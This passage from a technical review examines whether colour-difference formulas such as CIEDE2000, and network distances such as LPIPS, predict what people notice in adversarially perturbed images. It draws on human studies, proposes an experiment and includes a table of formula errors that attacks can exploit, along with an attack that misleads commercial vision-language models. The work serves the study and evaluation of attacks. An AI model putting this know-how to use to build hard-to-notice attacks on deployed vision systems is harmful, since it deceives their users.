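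The other colour attack did much worse. Laidlaw and colleagues included ReColorAdv, the recolouring attack from *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They collected about 14,000 same-or-different answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three limits each. Participants called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different. The table shows how often they called perturbed pairs different, followed by how often the attack fooled a classifier trained to resist it:

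| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7% / 30.4% | 11% / 44.3% | 39% / 55.7% |
| L2 | 8% / 40.6% | 12% / 59.0% | 51% / 88.5% |
| stAdv | 8% / 28.1% | 17% / 34.7% | 37% / 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% / 14.8% | 42% / 30.8% | 75% / 71.1% |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 7% / 47.9% | 9% / 68.6% | 25% / 91.8% |
| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 14% / 76.5% | 27% / 98.4% | 45% / 100% |

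At the medium limit, people noticed ReColorAdv more than three times as often as the L2 attack, and it fooled its classifier about half as often. ReColorAdv at the small limit was still slightly more noticeable than the L2 attack at the medium limit. The success rates are not strictly comparable, because each attack was tested on a different classifier.

ReColorAdv applies one colour transformation to the whole picture, so pixels of a similar colour change together. For example, a whole sky may shift slightly towards green. The CIEDE2000 attacks choose each pixel's change separately and can scatter their changes, so ReColorAdv's poor result doesn't apply to them. The result does show that changing colours isn't enough to make an attack inconspicuous.

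### How well distance measures predict what people notice

In an early study of $L_p$ norms and human perception, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to categorise perturbed tiny images of handwritten digits and objects. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that people could categorise two images differently even when both were equally far from the original in the L0 norm (the number of changed values), L2 or L∞. Sen and colleagues point out that people notice a change in an ordinary photograph long before it makes them mistake a cat for something else, so this test is a poor measure of whether a perturbation is visible.

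In their own study, participants started from an original photograph and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until they could just notice it. They could go back to the original at any time. The study used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, with ten kinds of perturbation. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change at a known point, and the researchers kept only the results of the 42 people, out of 68, who stopped near it in all four.

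This kind of adjustment quickly gives a threshold for each person, but response bias still affects the result because a cautious person waits longer before stopping. The study compares perturbations within the same group of people, so the bias should affect all the perturbations about equally.

The most informative comparison was between two ways of changing the red channel of 288 pixels in the cat photograph. The median person needed a change of 62 steps to notice it when the pixels were scattered at random, but only 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Any $L_p$ norm is the same for two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount, so no choice of $p$ can explain the difference. C2 also ignores position, though it could differ between the two sets of pixels because their colours differ.

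In another comparison, on the panda image, people needed a median of 57.5 steps to notice changes in the red channel of 288 scattered pixels, but only 31 steps when all three channels changed at 96 scattered pixels. Both perturbations alter 288 values, so the two thresholds would be equal if L2 matched perception.

CIEDE2000 may do no better here. On a dark grey with RGB values of 100, raising red by 57 gives a ΔE00 of about 20, and raising all three channels by 31 gives about 12. A perfect measure would give two just-noticeable perturbations the same value, but with the different numbers of pixels taken into account, C2 is about 346 for the red dots and 121 for the grey ones. This is only a rough check, because the panda photograph also contains other colours and these colour differences are well above the range CIEDE2000 is meant for, but it suggests that CIEDE2000 can overestimate how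 visible isolated coloured dots are on grey.

The spatial pattern also affected how easily people noticed changes in brightness. On the panda image, they noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels at an average of 6.5 steps, but a change to the whole image only at 9.9. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to see. On the macaw image, the median person noticed noise from PGD, a standard iterative attack, at an L2 norm of 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, and an equal change to every value at 4,402. These norms correspond to about 2 steps per channel value for the noise and 8.5 for the equal change.

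PerC-AL's targeted perturbations average about half a step on the same measure, and comparable Carlini–Wagner perturbations average slightly less. If people are about as sensitive to these perturbations as to PGD noise, most people would miss both. The comparison with PGD noise is only approximate because PerC-AL concentrates its changes, but it is a reason to test visibility at high confidence margins, where the perturbations are larger.

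Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM, earth mover's distance and distances between the internal features of Inception v3. None had the same value for all just-noticeable images. The L3 norm came closest, but it also varied a lot. The feature distance was especially poor: for the macaw, its median was 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots and 13.6 for just-noticeable PGD noise. The PGD noise was generated to attack that same network, so it would be expected to change the network's features much more than equally noticeable dots.

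### Fifteen fidelity measures and a missing colour formula

Fezza and colleagues collected ratings in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They made 360 perturbed images from twelve photographs, using six attacks at five strengths. Eighteen people compared each image with its original, which they knew was always on the left, and rated the damage from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". Every pair contained a perturbed image, so the study could not measure how often people report damage to an unaltered image. Some ratings of 4, "perceptible, but not annoying", may therefore come from participants who expected damage but did not see it.

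They then compared the average ratings with fifteen measures of image fidelity and with three norms. A selection of the results:

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| FSIM | 0.891 | 0.943 |
| FSIMc, its colour version | 0.900 | 0.944 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD ("most apparent distortion") did best. None of the fifteen measures is a colour-difference formula. The paper describes only FSIMc as a version for colour images, and FSIMc barely improves on plain FSIM.

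The paper concludes that $L_p$ norms are unsuitable for measuring perceived perturbations. That is fair for L∞, but the evidence against L2 is weak. L2 has a higher rank correlation than thirteen of the fifteen measures. It ties with PSNR because, for images of equal size, PSNR is L2 on a reversed logarithmic scale. Their linear correlations differ only because a fitted curve suits one scale better than the other.

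The perturbation strengths in this study also ranged from invisible to extreme. A measure can easily separate a faint perturbation from one that ruins the picture and still fail to predict which of two faint ones people will notice.

L2 did worse in the online study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Of the measures compared, LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image-classification network, correlated best (0.94) with the share of image pairs that people called different. Even LPIPS from an untrained network did better than L2. The two studies probably disagree because all six attacks in the laboratory study add noise, while the online study included displaced pixels and recolouring, which can produce a large L2 norm without looking equally bad. RGB and CIEDE2000 attacks both add a separate change to each pixel, so L2 may be harder to beat in that comparison than the online study suggests.

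The correlation of 0.94 is also between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of a single perturbed photograph. In the table of detection rates above, PPGD and LPA had identical LPIPS limits, yet at the medium limit people noticed LPA 27 per cent of the time and PPGD 9 per cent. This may be partly because PPGD doesn't always reach the limit. LPA is also the stronger attack, and a stronger optimiser may find more changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates.

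### Spotting perturbed images without the original

Two more recent studies tested people on single images. For the first, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. Each person judged ten photographs of birds in five versions, one clean and four attacked with L∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. People almost always missed the weakest perturbations. They identified most of the perturbed images at 4 steps or more, and over 80 per cent at 8 steps.

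These rates probably overstate how suspicious such an image would look to someone who saw it on its own. The participants had seen examples of clean and perturbed images beforehand. They also saw each bird five times, so they could compare a noisy version with their memory of a cleaner one. And with four out of five images perturbed, it made sense to answer "perturbed" when in doubt. However, the low detection rate at 1 step shows that people weren't giving that answer every time.

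The second study comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, who are not the group behind the CIEDE2000 attacks. Their method, M-Attack-V2, makes commercial models that interpret pictures describe one image as if it were another. In their study, ten groups of people labelled 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order:

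| L∞ limit | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
| 8 steps | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |

At 16 steps, people flagged fewer than half of the perturbed images, but they hardly ever flagged a clean one, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. They were reluctant to flag images, and a more suspicious group might have caught many more of the perturbed ones. The claim that 58 per cent of the images "pass the human check" therefore holds only for observers as cautious as these.

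In a second test, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16 steps. The researchers told them that half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. People picked 84 per cent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, 30 per cent from the original M-Attack and 32 per cent from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, these rates average 50 per cent however visible the perturbations are, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how often people detect a perturbation.

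The ranking is still informative. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA have nearly the same L2 norm, yet people picked AnyAttack's images far more often. M-Attack-V2 has an L2 norm about a fifth larger than M-Attack's, but people picked the two about equally often. So larger RGB changes aren't necessarily more visible, even without a colour-difference formula. However, ten participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

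Across the three studies that included an L∞ limit of 8 steps, people reported a change in 27, 39 and over 80 per cent of cases. The 39 per cent comes from the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, where people had just seen the original and might have been expected to report changes most often. The photographs, attacks and instructions all differed between the studies. Researchers who justify a limit by citing a detection rate from another study should check that the conditions were similar.

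### Re-using the existing answers

A first test of CIEDE2000 wouldn't need new participants, because Sen and colleagues, Fezza and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues all released their data. A researcher could compute C2 for those images and see whether it predicts the participants' answers better than L2, ΔE76 or LPIPS does. The just-noticeable images would be especially useful, since a good measure should give them all about the same value.

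A good result would still not answer the main question, because none of those attacks minimised CIEDE2000, so they were not optimised in a way that would exploit its errors. Answering it requires new images.

### A study that would settle the question

The experiment should change only the distance measure. PerC-AL is convenient for this because it already rounds to 8 bits and accepts a confidence margin, and its colour step can follow the gradient of any distance. It would minimise L2 for one set of images, accumulated ΔE76 for another, and C2 for a third, with C2 computed by code that gives the correct values for Sharma's test pairs. Including the ΔE76 set would separate the effect of CIEDE2000 from that of CIELAB.

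To match the attacks on strength, the researchers would make every image reach a margin of 40 on the same classifier. Images that are only just misclassified would be a poor choice, because people might not notice the perturbation in any of the three kinds. The researchers should also measure transfer to other classifiers, since equal margins don't guarantee equal transfer.

Detection should be tested by forced choice, with participants seeing the original above an exact copy and a perturbed version and picking the perturbed one. The screen should be calibrated to sRGB and show each image pixel for pixel, at a fixed viewing distance and for a fixed time. Each participant should see each photograph only once, in one of its three perturbed versions, so that nobody can learn where to look. A pilot run could adjust the viewing time until people pick the L2 images correctly about 75 per cent of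 the time, so that detection rates for the other sets can be higher or lower.

The photographs should fall into four groups according to the chroma and texture of the originals:

| | Smooth | Textured |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | C2 should have its largest advantage | Some advantage, but texture hides all three kinds |
| Near grey | Little or no advantage | Little advantage, and low detection throughout |

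These predictions follow from the formula's weights and from the way texture hides small changes. An average over all photographs could hide a large advantage in one group, or make an advantage look general when it comes only from pictures of flowers and parrots.

### How many photographs and people

Suppose that people pick the L2 images correctly 75 per cent of the time and the C2 images 65 per cent of the time. Sensitivity ($d'$) then falls from about 0.95 for the L2 images to 0.54 for the C2 images, which would be useful to an attacker. If all answers were independent, about 330 answers for each kind of image would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

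They aren't independent, because some photographs will favour C2 much more than others. The calculation should therefore treat the photograph as the unit. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates, $m$ the number of answers for each version of a photograph, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true advantage from one photograph to the next. The number of photographs needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\tau^2 + \dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{m}\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

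With 20 answers for each version and a $\tau$ of 15 percentage points, this gives 34. Adding a small allowance for estimating the variation from the data raises it to 36. The value of $\tau$ is a guess that a pilot run should replace.

The study would use 144 photographs, in four groups of 36, with three versions of each. If 60 participants each judged one version of every photograph, they would give 8,640 answers, or 20 for each version of each photograph. At eight seconds a trial, a session would last about 20 minutes. The study would be smaller than several already published.

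More participants would not make up for too few photographs. With 200 answers for each version instead of 20, the study would still need about 21 photographs per group. Aydin and colleagues used ten photographs and 77 answers for each version. Under the same assumptions, a study with those numbers would miss a true gap of 10 points more than half the time.

Comparing the groups with each other takes more data. With 36 photographs per group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points in C2's advantage between two groups. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 72 photographs per group.

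If people find the C2 images harder to spot than the L2 images but no harder than the ΔE76 images, attackers and evaluators can use plain CIELAB distance and avoid the awkward gradients of CIEDE2000. If people spot all three equally often, the larger RGB changes don't make the perturbation more visible, but they have no advantage either, since the L2 attack reaches the same margin with smaller changes.

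## Where colour-difference formulas mispredict what people see

CIEDE2000 assumes large, flat patches of colour, fixed lighting and an average observer. A perturbed photograph on a screen departs from these conditions in several ways, each causing a different kind of error. Some of these errors only make the measurement less precise, but others let an attack reduce its measured colour difference without making the perturbation harder to see.

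### Fine noise and even tints

Suppose we raise the blue channel of a middle-grey image by 15 everywhere. ΔE00 is then 7.7 at every pixel, and the image has an obvious tint. If we instead raise blue by 15 at half the pixels, in a chessboard pattern, and lower it by 15 at the rest, ΔE00 is still 7.6 or 7.7 at every pixel. C2 hardly changes, but from a normal viewing distance the image may look plain grey.

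The reason is that contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the faintest contrast a person can detect, depends on how fine a pattern is. Fineness is measured in cycles (one light and one dark stripe) per degree of the visual field. For brightness, people are most sensitive at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree and can still see strong patterns at about 50. For colour without any change in brightness, they are most sensitive to broad areas and cannot see even strong patterns above about 10 to 12 cycles per degree. At 37 pixels per degree, a pattern that alternates every pixel has at least 18 cycles per degree, so its colours blend.

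CIEDE2000 can also underestimate how visible a change is. Under good conditions, people can detect light and dark stripes of the most visible width at a contrast of about half a per cent. At that contrast on a middle grey, each stripe differs from the average by a ΔE00 of 0.1, far below the usual threshold of 1.

S-CIELAB, which Zhang and Wandell introduced in 1997, blurs both images much as the eye does before it compares them:

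1. Convert each image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, red–green and blue–yellow.
2. Blur each channel with a filter that matches the eye's sensitivity at the chosen viewing distance. The colour channels need more blur than the brightness channel.
3. Convert the blurred images to CIELAB.
4. Compute the colour difference at every pixel. The original method uses ΔE76, but ΔE00 works too.

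Blurring doesn't affect the even tint, which keeps its ΔE00 of 7.7. If the filter blends the alternating pixels completely, their average differs from the original grey by about one step of blue, and ΔE00 falls to about 0.7.

To use S-CIELAB, the user has to supply the number of pixels per degree of visual angle, and the result holds only for the corresponding viewing distance. An attack that minimised S-CIELAB differences would push its changes into fine colour patterns, which could become visible when someone zoomed in.

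*CSV* (2018) describes a cruder remedy, which is to average each image over small square windows and apply CIEDE2000 to the averages. Averaging removes fine noise from the score, along with any other change that cancels out within a window. If half of a window becomes 20 units lighter and the other half 20 units darker, the score doesn't change, no matter how visible the edge between the halves is.

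### What texture hides

The same noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel, an effect vision scientists call masking. The nerve cells that would respond to the noise are already responding to gravel of similar fineness, and each further increase in contrast raises their response by less. Adding the noise therefore changes their response less than it would in the sky.

S-CIELAB doesn't account for masking. Its filters blur the perturbation by the same amount whatever image content lies beneath it, so the same noise gets nearly the same score in sky as in gravel of the same average colour. PerC-AL's optional texture weight is one attempt to correct this.

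SSIM includes a form of masking. For each small window of the original $x$ and the altered image $y$, it computes

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. On the 0–255 scale, $c_1$ is usually 6.5 and $c_2$ is 58.5. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 4 steps to a perfectly flat window, SSIM falls from 1 to about 0.79. In a window where the image itself has a standard deviation of 30, the same noise lowers it only to 0.99.

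SSIM usually compares greyscale copies of the images, so a perturbation that changes colour but keeps every pixel's grey value constant gets a perfect SSIM of 1, however strong the colour change. SSIM is therefore a poor check on CIEDE2000 attacks, which put much of their change into colour.

### Large differences and HyAB

The standard recommends CIEDE2000 for differences of up to 5 CIELAB units. Beyond that, the formula's chroma weight shrinks large chroma differences too much. In CIELAB, a yellow with a chroma of 80 is twice as far from a grey of the same lightness as a yellow with a chroma of 40. Its ΔE00 from the grey is only 36 per cent larger, 28.6 against 21.1, because the formula divides the chroma difference by a weight that grows with the average chroma of the pair.

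Abasi, Amani Tehran and Fairchild proposed HyAB in 2020 for very large differences. It is a hybrid of two ways of measuring distance:

$$\Delta E_{\text{HyAB}} = |\Delta L^*| + \sqrt{(\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

HyAB adds the lightness difference to the straight-line distance in the colour plane. If lightness differs by 30 and colour by 40, plain CIELAB distance is 50 and HyAB is 70. HyAB matched people's judgements of very large differences better than plain CIELAB distance or CIEDE2000. Because it has no chroma weight, it places the two yellows 40 and 80 units from grey.

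This matters for attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and for the isolated dots that people in Sen and colleagues' study only just noticed at a ΔE00 of around 20. Most pixels in a PerC-AL image change too little for it to matter.

Newer formulas don't necessarily solve the problem. Yıldız (2026), in *Helmlab*, presents a colour space with 72 parameters, fitted mainly to 3,813 pairs of flat colours. Yıldız scores it with STRESS, now a common measure of how far a formula's predictions $\Delta E_i$ are from being proportional to the differences $\Delta V_i$ that people report:

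$$\text{STRESS} = 100\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\Delta E_i - F\,\Delta V_i)^2}{F^2\sum_i \Delta V_i^2}}.$$

The factor $F$ puts the two on the same scale. A score of 0 is perfect, and other scores are roughly percentage errors. Helmlab scores 22.5 on the 3,813 pairs and CIEDE2000 scores 29.2. Yıldız estimates that Helmlab would score about 24.3 on pairs it wasn't fitted to, which is still clearly better than CIEDE2000. But on 82 pairs of 3D-printed spheres with large colour differences, Helmlab does worse than CIEDE2000, scoring 35.9 against 32.6.

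*Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026) uses regression on judgements of 2,000 colour pairs to predict directly from two RGB values whether people will call the colours similar. Like Helmlab, it compares one colour with another, so it can't correct errors caused by patterns or texture.

### Dark screens, bright screens and blue

CIELAB divides every colour by the reference white, so CIEDE2000 gives the same result for a dim screen and a bright one, even though the differences people see change with brightness. The formula is unreliable for colours darker than 1 candela per square metre (cd/m²), and researchers have not verified it above 100 cd/m², a level that many screens exceed. It also underestimates differences near the blue primary that sRGB shares with standard television.

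In 2019 the International Telecommunication Union published ΔE-ITP, a measure for television and high-dynamic-range screens. It starts from the absolute amount of light, applies a curve based on how the eye's threshold changes with brightness, and separates the result into intensity $I$ and two colour coordinates, $C_T$ and $C_P$. The difference is a straight-line distance:

$$\Delta E_{\text{ITP}} = 720\sqrt{(\Delta I)^2 + (\Delta T)^2 + (\Delta P)^2}, \qquad T = 0.5\,C_T, \quad P = C_P.$$

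A value of 1 means that a difference is potentially just noticeable. For a single 8-bit step on a middle grey, the two measures give:

| Peak brightness of the screen | ΔE00 | ΔE-ITP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cd/m² | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 cd/m² | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 500 cd/m² | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The gap is much wider for blue. Raising the red channel of pure blue by 51 steps gives a ΔE00 of 1.6, about four times the value for the grey step. On a 100 cd/m² screen, the same change gives a ΔE-ITP of about 17, sixteen times the value for the grey step. An attack that minimises CIEDE2000 would therefore make changes to saturated blues that are large by ΔE-ITP.

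ΔE-ITP still compares pixels one at a time, so it has the same problems with noise and texture. It also depends on the brightness of the viewer's screen, which an image file doesn't record. An evaluator can compute ΔE-ITP at a few plausible brightness levels and report the highest value.

Some evidence suggests that CIEDE2000 is less accurate on ordinary screens than on physical samples. Yıldız collected 3,552 judgements from at least 71 people using their own monitors. CIEDE2000's error (STRESS) on these judgements was 62.5, more than twice its error on physical samples. However, the monitors were uncalibrated and the participants came from Yıldız's personal network, so this is weak evidence until someone repeats the study under controlled conditions.

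### Different eyes

CIELAB assumes a standard observer, an average of measurements on people with normal colour vision. Real observers differ in their cone pigments, and the lens of the eye yellows with age and absorbs more blue light. Two people looking at the same screen can therefore disagree about whether a small change to blue is visible.

Colour-vision deficiency causes larger errors. People with a red–green deficiency miss many changes that have a large CIEDE2000 difference, so the formula usually overestimates what they can see. It can also underestimate it. Some of them lack the cones most sensitive to long wavelengths, so reds look darker to them than to other people. They may then see a perturbation that swaps red for green at constant $L^*$ as a pattern in brightness, and fine patterns are easier to see in brightness than in colour. An evaluator can check for this by simulating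 the deficiency on both images before comparing them, although a simulation represents only a typical case.

### Thirty thousand pairs of photographs

The best evidence on photographs comes from *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which used 30,000 pairs of pictures based on 1,000 scenes. In about a third of the pairs, the same scene was photographed with two different phones, so the pictures don't line up exactly. The other pairs are perfectly aligned and differ by Photoshop adjustments, phone filters or a wrong colour profile. Twenty people with normal colour vision rated every pair on calibrated monitors over four months, using five pairs of greys as a scale.

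They also trained a small neural network, CD-Net, on part of the data. It converts each pixel and its surroundings to 12 coordinates instead of three, measures a distance between them and averages it over the image. For comparison, they tested 33 existing measures, some of them also on flat colour patches and on a set of images with noise-like damage. The STRESS scores include:

| Measure | Aligned photographs | Noise-like damage | Flat patches |
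|---|---|---|---|
| CIELAB (ΔE76) | 31.2 | 18.8 | 45.2 |
| CIEDE2000 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| S-CIELAB, with ΔE00 | 30.1 | 17.6 | – |
| HyAB | 30.9 | – | – |
| SSIM | 39.4 | 17.0 | – |
| FLIP | 29.3 | 12.6 | 40.8 |
| LPIPS | 47.3 | 14.2 | 81.9 |
| CD-Net | 20.9 | 15.5 | 38.9 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, since they depend on the range of differences in each dataset.

CIEDE2000's large advantage over plain CIELAB on flat patches nearly disappears on photographs, and it does slightly worse than CIELAB on noise-like damage. Wang and colleagues averaged CIEDE2000 values over all pixels, so their result isn't a direct test of C2, but it still weakens the case for using the more complex formula to predict what people see in an image.

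S-CIELAB's results fit its design, which blurs images before comparing their colours. Blurring hardly affects the broad changes made by filters and colour profiles, so S-CIELAB does no better than CIEDE2000 on the photographs. It does better on noise-like damage, but only by 1.6 points.

Adversarial perturbations resemble the noise-like damage more than a phone filter, so the middle column is probably the best guide. FLIP does best in that column. It was designed to predict the differences people see when they flip between two images, and it combines contrast-sensitivity filters, HyAB and extra weight for edges. Wang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS and FLIP may have benefited from training on similar images. This is a reasonable concern for LPIPS, but FLIP is built from formulas, so the concern would apply only to how its settings were tuned.

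CD-Net's advantage on photographs comes partly from training on the same kind of pairs, though never on the same scenes. A version that processes one pixel at a time has a STRESS of 24.8 on all pairs, aligned or not, compared with 21.4 for the full network and 31.4 for CIEDE2000. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from a better conversion of single colours and the rest from using the surrounding pixels. When Wang and colleagues split the raters into two groups of ten and compared the groups' averages, the mean STRESS was 19.3, so there isn't much room for further improvement.

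The most common perceived difference in the dataset is about 3.5 CIELAB units, which is clearly visible. These scores therefore show how well a measure predicts the size of a visible change. A measure that scores well may still predict poorly whether people notice a faint change. None of the images contains an adversarial perturbation.

### Measures that compare regions

A 2024 measure, MS-SWD, drops the assumption that each pixel should match the pixel in the same place. The measure, which He, Wang and colleagues describe in *Multiscale Sliced Wasserstein Distances as Perceptual Color Difference Measures*, converts both images to CIELAB at five sizes, passes them through 128 random filters, and sorts each filter's outputs from lowest to highest. It then averages the differences between the two images' sorted outputs. Similar regions tend to have similar ranks, so the measure compares them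 even if they have moved.

On the photographs from different phones, MS-SWD has a STRESS of 28.4 and CIEDE2000 has 30.7 (lower is better). When the researchers also flip one picture of each pair from left to right, MS-SWD's correlation with the human ratings stays at 0.84, while CIEDE2000's falls to 0.17. But on perfectly aligned pairs, MS-SWD has the worse STRESS, 34.0 against 29.9. An adversarial image is always perfectly aligned with its original, so MS-SWD's main strength, tolerating misalignment, is of no use here.

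Trained measures do better on these data. A version of MS-SWD with learned filters scores 21.9 on aligned pairs, and CD-Flow, a network with 60 million parameters, scores 16.6. Chen, Wang and colleagues designed CD-Flow partly to fix a weakness they saw in CD-Net, which may convert two different images to the same coordinates (*Learning a Deep Color Difference Metric for Photographic Images*, 2023). The distance between those images would be zero, although people might easily tell them apart. An attacker minimising this distance could exploit such pairs.

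### Do network-based distances work better?

If $\phi(x)$ is a long list of a network's internal outputs for image $x$, scaled so that no layer dominates because of its size, the LPIPS distance is

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

The original version of LPIPS also weights the layers' outputs to fit human judgements. Because the layers respond to edges, patterns and shapes, LPIPS can distinguish perturbations with identical lists of pixel differences. This probably explains its good score on noise-like damage and its high correlation with what people noticed in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

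LPIPS compares colours very poorly. On flat patches, its STRESS is 81.9, nearly three times that of CIEDE2000. An attack limited only by LPIPS might therefore shift the colour of a smooth area more than the score indicates.

Other networks may share this weakness. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested 50 networks on flat colours around 18 reference colours. For each reference, they took 250 colours that CIEDE2000 places inside the human threshold and 250 outside it, then compared the 250 inside with the 250 that each network treated as most similar to the reference. They measured overlap as the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The best network averaged about 0.22, and overlap was lowest for blues.

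These numbers are hard to accept. Picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would give an overlap of about 0.33, so every network would have done worse than chance. The sampling may have differed from the published description. The "human" thresholds also come from CIEDE2000 rather than new tests with people, so some of the disagreement in blue could be error in the formula. The LPIPS score on flat patches is stronger evidence than these overlaps.

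*A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) proposes EDOKS, a hand-built measure that uses both geometry and colour. On a large set of human choices between two distorted images, it matches those choices more often than other hand-built measures do and nearly as often as network-based ones.

### Two ways to fool an image distance

An adversary can try to keep the measured distance small for two images that look different, which helps an attack under a perceptual limit. An adversary can also try to make the distance large for two images that look the same, and most of the published evidence concerns this failure.

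Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies. In every set, all the human judges had agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. The researchers slightly perturbed that copy until the distance measure ranked it as the farther one. The table gives the share of correct judgements that they reversed. The PGD attack could change each channel value by at most about 4 steps. The last column is for images made to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS and then given to the other measures:

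| Measure | PGD | One changed pixel | Made against LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% | 12% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 33% |

LPIPS matches human judgements more often than L2 or SSIM on unattacked images, but PGD fools it more often than it fools either of them. The claim that people wouldn't notice the perturbations rests on small pixel differences and the researchers' own inspection. That claim is doubtful for the one-pixel attack, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and a single odd pixel may stand out.

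The last column shows that using one measure to check another can mislead. The two versions of LPIPS share many errors, so a good score on one does little to confirm a good score on the other. L2 is the least affected by this problem.

Researchers have tried to make these distances more robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that small L∞ perturbations can produce a large LPIPS distance between images that look alike, and presents a hardened version that keeps the distance small. *LipSim* (2023) reports that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 halves the accuracy of DreamSim, a newer network-based distance, and one of 2.0 reduces it to zero. It proposes a distance with a provable limit on how much a small change in pixels can alter the result. This limit prevents a tiny change from producing a large distance, but a visible change could still produce a small one.

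Wang and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of the failure that helps attackers, where a measure gives a small distance between images that look very different. They changed random noise step by step to minimise its distance from a reference photograph. When CD-Net measured the distance, the noise turned into the photograph. With four larger networks trained on the same ratings, the distance fell far below the supposed just-noticeable difference of 2.3 while the image still looked completely different from the reference. One of those networks, a ResNet-18, had the best STRESS of any measure in the study, 18.0 on aligned pairs, so accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show that a measure is safe to optimise.

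He et al. found a similar problem when they ran MS-SWD with too few image sizes. The distance came close to zero while objects were visibly broken up. Five sizes were enough to recover a 256 × 256 image. Both tests start far from the reference, whereas an attack starts at the original, so it may not reach such extreme images, but it could still find smaller changes that the measure ignores.

LPIPS can still be useful as supporting evidence. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on the change to each channel value to attacks that limit the sum of all changes. On ImageNet, a cap of 4 steps kept 95 per cent of one attack's success and lowered its median LPIPS by 68 per cent and its median DISTS by 62 per cent. Shirian and colleagues describe this as lower measured distortion and explicitly don't claim it shows that the changes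 are invisible to people. They are right to be cautious, although their scores are more credible than many because their attacks don't minimise either distance.

### Errors that an optimiser would exploit

Suppose a formula's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If an evaluator averages its scores over 100 images, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 2 per cent. But if an attacker makes 1,000 equally visible perturbations and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score will typically be about 65 per cent too low. A gradient attack searches far more possibilities and moves directly towards those that lower the score.

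An error is therefore most dangerous if the attacker can control what causes it:

| Source of error in CIEDE2000 or C2 | Can an attack exploit it? |
|---|---|
| Underestimated changes in saturated blue | Yes. The gradient favours these changes wherever the image contains such blues. |
| Position of the changes ignored | Yes, if visible arrangements fool the classifier better. They cost nothing extra. |
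| Large chroma differences underestimated | Partly. C2 squares each difference, which discourages large ones. |
| Texture ignored | Partly. Changes in smooth areas are too cheap, but those in busy areas are too expensive. |
| Screen brightness and differences between observers | Usually not, because the attacker doesn't choose the screen or the viewer. |

CIEDE2000's predictions are particularly doubtful for highly saturated colours. Few of the paint and textile samples used to fit its weights are as vivid as the brightest greens and blues on a screen, so the formula has to extrapolate for these colours, which are also where it allows the largest RGB changes. If the weights are wrong for them, a PerC attack will concentrate its changes where the score is least reliable.

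Scoring the finished images with a second measure helps only if that measure makes different errors. ΔE76 uses the same colour space as CIEDE2000 and also ignores pixel position, so it can't reveal much about errors caused by either. FLIP would be a better check on a CIEDE2000 attack because it accounts for spatial patterns and performs well on noise-like damage. If the attack also minimised FLIP, the evaluator would need another measure.

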